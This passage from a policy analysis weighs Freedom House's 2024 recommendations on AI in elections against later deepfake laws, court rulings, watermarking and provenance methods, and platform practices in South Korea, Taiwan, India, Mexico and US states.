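South Korea has used its law mainly to get posts deleted. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections, the commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake-related posts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. It had also filed two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings. The 2025 presidential race had produced 10,510 cases, but the two elections are hard to compare because local elections have far more candidates. The figures also can't show whether the ban deterred other people from making deepfakes.

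Some of the cases involved real deception. A candidate for district mayor in Ulsan posted a fake news report of an endorsement by TIME magazine, and he withdrew after the commission filed a complaint. But Open Net Korea pointed out that the commission had said before the ban existed that it could pursue false deepfakes under the older offence of publishing false facts. The ban therefore mainly extends the law to material that isn't false, including posts by fans, who often ask the commission why it interferes with them. It also puts satire at risk. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* describes a complaint in May 2025 that included videos with AI newsreaders and images of candidates in prison uniforms, a familiar sort of political insult. In October 2025, Open Net asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban.

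This record supports Funk and colleagues' view that the South Korean law is too broad, although the law has not usually led to heavy criminal penalties. In December 2025, MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reported fines of 5 million won for two people. This is half the minimum fine for the criminal offence, so these were probably administrative fines for a lesser breach.

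Taiwan's procedure has a different problem, which is speed. If a fake appears on the Thursday evening before a Saturday vote, the platform has until Sunday to act, even if the police confirm the fake on Friday. The police may also be unable to tell whether a video is fake. Taipei Times (2023) described an investigation that found only a 60 percent chance that one disputed video was a deepfake. The act sets no percentage at which a video counts as confirmed. In July 2026 a lawmaker warned that local police still lacked the equipment to examine deepfakes, according to OECD's *Concerns Over AI Deepfake Detection Capacity Ahead of Taiwan Elections* (2026).

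Taiwanese authorities have since taken on a larger role. For the 2026 local elections, every district prosecutors' office had to set up a disinformation centre (Washinmura, *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections*, 2026). Prosecutors can issue corrections and notify platforms to remove content. They can also ask the police to block a website by stopping its name from resolving to its internet address (Washinmura, *Taipei District Prosecutors Office Establishes National Deepfake Disinformation Processing Center*, 2026). Such blocking is in tension with the criterion of independent implementation. Satirists also have reason to be cautious, because in April 2026 a mayoral candidate's campaign said it would take legal action against a cartoonist over an alleged deepfake image (Huang and Wang, *Lee Sze-chuan Accuses Deepfake Image of Defamation and Plans Legal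 Action*, 2026).

Funk and colleagues still seem right to prefer Taiwan's removal procedure, since a candidate can't use it against a video that nobody would believe. The criminal penalties and prosecutors' newer powers are harder to approve of.

### Less data and fewer researchers

While governments were writing these rules, many social media companies laid off staff who worked on safety, deception and human rights, and made it harder for outsiders to study their platforms. X put its data interface behind a very expensive paywall, and in September 2023 it banned nearly all scraping (automated copying of posts). Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and offered a far more limited replacement. The effects were worse for groups with little money. William Bird, the director of Media Monitoring Africa, said high costs and closed platforms left his organisation fighting disinformation "with our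 hands tied behind our back", according to allAfrica's *Lies, Damned Lies and Dodgy Data*.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create, publish detailed transparency reports and give researchers access to data. In April 2024 the European Commission added election guidelines, which called on companies to label political ads and AI-generated content and to staff their election teams adequately. The Commission also opened proceedings against X, partly over election-related risks, and against Meta over deceptive political advertising. Funk and colleagues had less confidence in the EU's separate Code of Practice on Disinformation, because signing it was voluntary and its effects were hard to track.

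Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act has been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million on X, for failing to give researchers access to public data, using misleading verification badges and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. The fine supports the report's view that binding rules can hold platforms accountable for withholding data. It doesn't show that the act protected the 2024 European elections, since it came 18 months after the vote and none of its grounds concerned the handling of election risks.

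Political pressure reduced the number of people able to use such data. In South Korea, legislators from President Yoon's party accused SNUFactCheck, the country's main independent fact-checking platform, of bias. A major sponsor reportedly withdrew as a result, and the platform suspended its work indefinitely in August 2024, the same year the country began deleting deepfakes.

In the United States, the Election Integrity Partnership studied false claims about the 2020 vote and sometimes reported them to platforms. False allegations that it had fuelled government censorship led to subpoenas from senior Republicans in Congress, as well as lawsuits and harassment. Other American researchers then scaled back their work or stopped discussing it publicly to avoid similar hostility and legal bills. India's government tried to create a fact-checking unit to "correct" reporting about official business,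 but the Supreme Court paused the plan.

These losses compound each other, because an investigator needs both the data and the freedom to publish what it shows. They can also make a worsening situation look better. Suppose researchers detect 50 of 100 covert campaigns at one election. At the next there are 150 campaigns, but the researchers have less data and fewer staff and find only 30. The published count would fall by 40 percent even though the actual number had risen by half. Any new law against such campaigns would then appear to have worked.

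## What did the report recommend, and what has become of those recommendations?

Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2024), published with the report, fall into five groups: free expression and access to information, information integrity, government surveillance, personal data, and a free and open internet. Most of the advice on elections and AI is under information integrity.

Freedom House wanted governments to set "strong rules" on AI in campaigns, starting with mandatory labels on ads that contain AI-generated images, audio or video. It was more cautious about bans, saying governments should "evaluate how to prohibit" deceptive uses, such as fabricating a statement by an opponent. Its other recommendations to governments, which would apply even without generative AI, were to give vetted researchers access to platform data while protecting users' privacy, and to support independent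 fact-checking, civic education and digital literacy training.

Freedom on the Net 2024 recommends that companies employ enough people to work on elections, safety and human rights, including specialists in particular countries. It also recommends that they share more data with researchers and keep developing watermarks. Under its recommendations, companies should check whether an election authority or regulator is politically independent before cooperating with it, and should document and assess any request to remove content.

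### How watermarks and provenance records work

Freedom House described watermarking as the use of a cryptographic signature. In practice, companies combine two techniques, and only one of them depends on a signature. This is the signed provenance record, for which the main industry standard is called C2PA. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI system writes a record of how it made the file.
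2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the file, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key.
4. Someone else's software checks the signature with a matching public key and recalculates the hash. If both checks succeed, the record came from the holder of the secret key and the content hasn't changed since.

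The record is attached to the file as metadata, so a screenshot of the picture doesn't include it. A valid record also doesn't mean the content is true, because a camera can sign a genuine video of a staged event.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes to an image that people can't see but a detector can find. In one simple scheme for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the AI system picks words from the "green" half more often. Ordinary writing would contain about 100 green words in every 200, give or take about seven, so a passage with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark. In a 20-word post, the same proportion is 14 green words, and ordinary writing would have 14 or more by chance about 6 percent of the time. Short political posts are therefore very hard to identify this way, and rewriting a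 longer passage can remove the pattern.

Watermarks can work well when a company uses its own detector to check content made with its own AI. In June 2026 the governor of Texas posted an image of what looked like a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. PolitiFact reported that Google's Gemini identified most or all of the image as made or edited with Google AI. But the image was already public, and a reader had to be suspicious enough to check it.

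Freedom House called watermarking "not a silver-bullet solution" and recommended combining it with visible labels and common industry standards. People can remove the signals that watermarking adds. OpenAI acknowledges this in the guidance for its verification tool, according to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. People can also use downloadable models that never add a watermark. A missing signal is therefore weak evidence that a video is real, and voters who learn to look for one may trust unmarked fakes more than before.

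Provenance records can also endanger people. If a record shows when and where a video was filmed and who owns the camera, it could help police find someone who filmed them beating a protester. Freedom House asked companies to consider this risk to human rights defenders and other vulnerable users. A system could leave out the person's identity and still show that nobody had altered the video, but viewers would then have less reason to trust its source.

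### No federal labelling rule in the United States

Freedom House asked Congress to direct the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to write rules on AI in campaigns. The FEC had declined to write such rules in September 2024, a month before the report came out. It said an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate applies regardless of the technology used. That ban might cover a fake message presented as coming from a rival's campaign, but it is much less clear that it covers an ad that names its real sponsor and shows the rival saying invented words.

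In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed that political ads on television and radio disclose their use of AI. Freedom House cited this proposal as a model. The proposal would not have covered ads that appeared only online. Brendan Carr, a commissioner who opposed it, became the FCC's chair in January 2025. In September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project noted that the federal government still did not require an AI disclaimer.

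Congress came closer to blocking state regulation of AI than to regulating campaigns itself. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, according to slides from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), but the Senate removed that provision.

### Labels and bans in the states

State legislatures moved much faster. NCSL (2024) counted 19 states with laws on AI in political messaging, and Kuckuk (2025), testifying to Vermont's legislature, put the number at 23. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reported 31 by June 2026. Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain election deepfakes even if labeled.

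Freedom House's labelling recommendation covers any campaign ad featuring AI-generated media, which makes it closer to Michigan's law than to Florida's. Michigan's 2023 legislation requires a disclaimer on political ads made wholly or substantially with AI. Florida's 2024 law applies only when AI content appears to show a real person doing something that didn't happen, and the content was made to harm a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. An ad with an AI-generated sunrise would probably need a label in Michigan but not in Florida.

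Suppose a group makes a realistic fake video of a candidate for governor confessing to a bribe. A Louisiana law passed in June 2026 would let the group run it with a clear warning, although defamation law would still apply. If the candidate were running for Congress, the Louisiana law wouldn't require a warning. In Maryland a warning would be no defence, but prosecutors would have to prove that the video harmed a voter or was intended to, not just that it misled voters about the candidate. The Maryland law doesn't define that harm. According to the Montana Legislature's *AI Elections Penalties*, the Texas ban covers only the last 30 days before an election, so it wouldn't apply to a video released in September.

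Bans are the most vulnerable to free-speech challenges because they stop people from expressing a political message at all. California's AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated election content. A man who had made deepfakes he called parody sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge temporarily blocked most of the law. According to NCSL's slides, the court accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law restricted more speech than that purpose required. A Minnesota legislator who had posted deepfakes of Kamala Harris also sued over that state's ban. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* reports that the case became better known for accusations that AI had written a misinformation expert's affidavit defending the law.

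Labelling laws allow the message but require the speaker to add words to it. They are usually easier to defend, since American campaigns already have to say who paid for an ad. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) found that states overwhelmingly preferred labels. But labelling rules can also fail in court. California's law allowed labelled parody, and the judge objected that the required label was so large it would fill the screen of the video in the case.

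In September 2026 another federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled against Montana's law, which MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes as requiring disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order stopped officials from enforcing the law only against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinated its ads. Still, the ruling is a warning to states that thought labeling requirements were safe from legal challenge. A rule that applies only to negative ads burdens critics more than supporters, and a court may well be suspicious of it for that reason.

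### Do the labelling laws work?

Many campaigns don't label their AI ads. In May 2026, 48 percent of the 33 AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found carried a disclaimer, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By September, 31 percent of 164 ads did, which implies a rate of about 27 percent among the newly added ads. The true share of AI ads with disclaimers may be lower, because the project finds some AI ads by searching for disclaimers. These figures don't show how many campaigns broke the law, since many ads didn't need a label.

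Enforcement has been weak. Tech Policy Press found no apparent prosecutions under these state laws for manipulated media in the 2024 elections. In 2026, Oregon officials investigated Jonathan Lockwood over a series of videos he posted during his unsuccessful congressional primary campaign. OPB (2026) called him a test case for the state's law. In New York, Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor released an ad showing AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani walking through a park. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported that the ad disclosed who had paid for it but did not disclose its use of AI, although state law required it to. Democrats filed a complaint in August, but a decision after election day would be of little use to voters who had already seen the ad.

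Even a label that appears on time may have little effect. A Kansas Press Association article describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which labels on misleading AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the claims. But labels that only said the content was AI-generated hardly changed people's willingness to share it. Another experiment found that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label said AI had written them, so labels can also cast doubt on true information. Kuckuk summarised the research as showing small effects that depend on the wording, and noted that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. If so, campaigns that label their content honestly are at a disadvantage unless the authorities quickly punish those that don't.

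### Do narrow rules stay narrow?

India followed the recommendation on labels in February 2026, when new rules required companies to label AI-generated content prominently. The same rules cut the deadline for social media platforms to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of the 2026 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, called the labelling a positive step but warned that the shorter deadline would push platforms to remove too much. A company that misses the deadline can lose its protection from liability for users' posts, according to commentary in the Overseas Press Club of America's *Press Freedom*.

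When an Indian official flags content such as a satirical video, the platform has three hours to decide whether the order is lawful. That leaves almost no time for the careful vetting of government requests that Freedom House recommended in 2024. According to Vesteinsson, the deadline applies to any content the authorities flag, whether or not AI made it. The fear of abuse is reasonable because India's government had already used its powers to restrict accounts linked to protesting farmers.

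In Mexico, the state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to reproduce someone's image or voice without permission, or to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation. The law included an exception for journalism, but in May 2026 the authorities used it to arrest two online journalists. They had apparently covered a video in which a local gang accused the state governor of corruption. The governor called the video AI-generated.

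The arrests seriously weaken the argument that an exception for journalism makes such a law safe. If the video was genuine, the governor's denial helped turn accurate reporting into a criminal matter, and reporters had good reason to tell the public it was circulating even if it was fake. An exception might eventually lead to an acquittal, but it didn't prevent the journalists' detention, which showed other reporters the risk of covering such a video.

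Vesteinsson thought that recent narrow AI laws on impersonation, harassment and child protection addressed real problems, but that officials had abused some of them to restrict expression. The examples of India and Mexico suggest that a law on a narrow subject can still create broad powers. Freedom House picked out these two examples as worrying, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show why it matters who decides that something is fake or unlawful, and whether a court reviews the decision before anyone removes a post or makes an arrest.

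### What companies did before the 2026 midterms

Companies mostly moved away from the report's advice on staffing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) assessed Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, and found that platforms had scaled back outside fact-checking and their trust and safety teams and were relying more on users and automated systems. These systems can handle far more posts, but nobody had tested them as the main oversight in a fast-moving American election.

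The institute found that platforms gave researchers little or no access to their new AI features, some of which had launched only months before the vote. Any access was voluntary, because the United States has no law like the EU's Digital Services Act requiring it. The platforms also disclosed little about how much AI had replaced human reviewers.

Companies made more progress on labelling and provenance. By June 2026, OpenAI was adding SynthID watermarks and C2PA records to generated media, while Google applied SynthID across its generative products and let people check files in Gemini. Meta planned to use C2PA records to identify AI content in ordinary posts. Candidates and journalists could also ask YouTube to remove AI imagery of themselves, according to Google's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. This could help a candidate facing a convincing fake, but someone at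 YouTube still has to distinguish fakes from satire.

Some AI developers also limited what campaigns could do. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI barred political ads from its platform and banned the use of its products for mass campaign messaging, but let campaigns use them for translation and everyday writing. OpenAI and Anthropic also worked with the nonprofit Democracy Works to give users reliable voting information. Other companies did less, so a campaign that one company turns away can often use another's products. Bernard found no clear election policies at xAI and no updated plan from Microsoft, which had made several commitments before the 2024 vote.

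### Are AI-specific election rules justified?

Critics can argue that it is odd for the report to recommend strong rules against AI-assisted disinformation after finding that it had a minimal impact on elections in 2023 and 2024, particularly when such rules can also catch parody and dissent. A hostile government would like to prohibit expression such as the Belarusian opposition's AI-generated candidate and Imran Khan's virtual speeches. Critics can also argue that the law should target deception regardless of the tool used, because a human impersonator or a misleading edit can do the same damage as a deepfake.

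Funk and colleagues reply that AI is becoming a routine part of campaigning and that governments can write proportionate rules for it. Waiting for proof that AI had changed an election would also mean waiting for something researchers can rarely measure. Events since 2024 support the prediction about routine use. In *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that many candidates were using AI to improve their own image and to make opponents look bad, though its effect on turnout was unclear.

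But routine use isn't evidence of harm, and it supports labels better than bans. Requiring a legible label on a paid ad that realistically shows a real person doing something they never did is a small burden on the advertiser, and it informs voters who may not be able to spot the fabrication themselves. Florida's approach is closer to this than Freedom House's broader recommendation, which would put the same warning on a fake confession and a cartoon, so voters would see it everywhere and probably learn to ignore it.

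The case for banning AI deception specifically is much weaker. Fabricated statements can do damage, and a correction may come too late, but a ban should cover fabrication by any method. Maryland's law partly does this, since it covers other digital tools as well as AI. A ban should also require proof of deliberate or reckless deception and leave the decision to an independent court. Even with these limits, the Mexican arrests are a good reason not to recommend such a law to governments that already jail their critics.

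The recommendation to open platform data is the easiest to defend, because it restricts nobody's speech and its value doesn't depend on how harmful AI turns out to be. It would also let researchers find out whether labels change what voters see and share.
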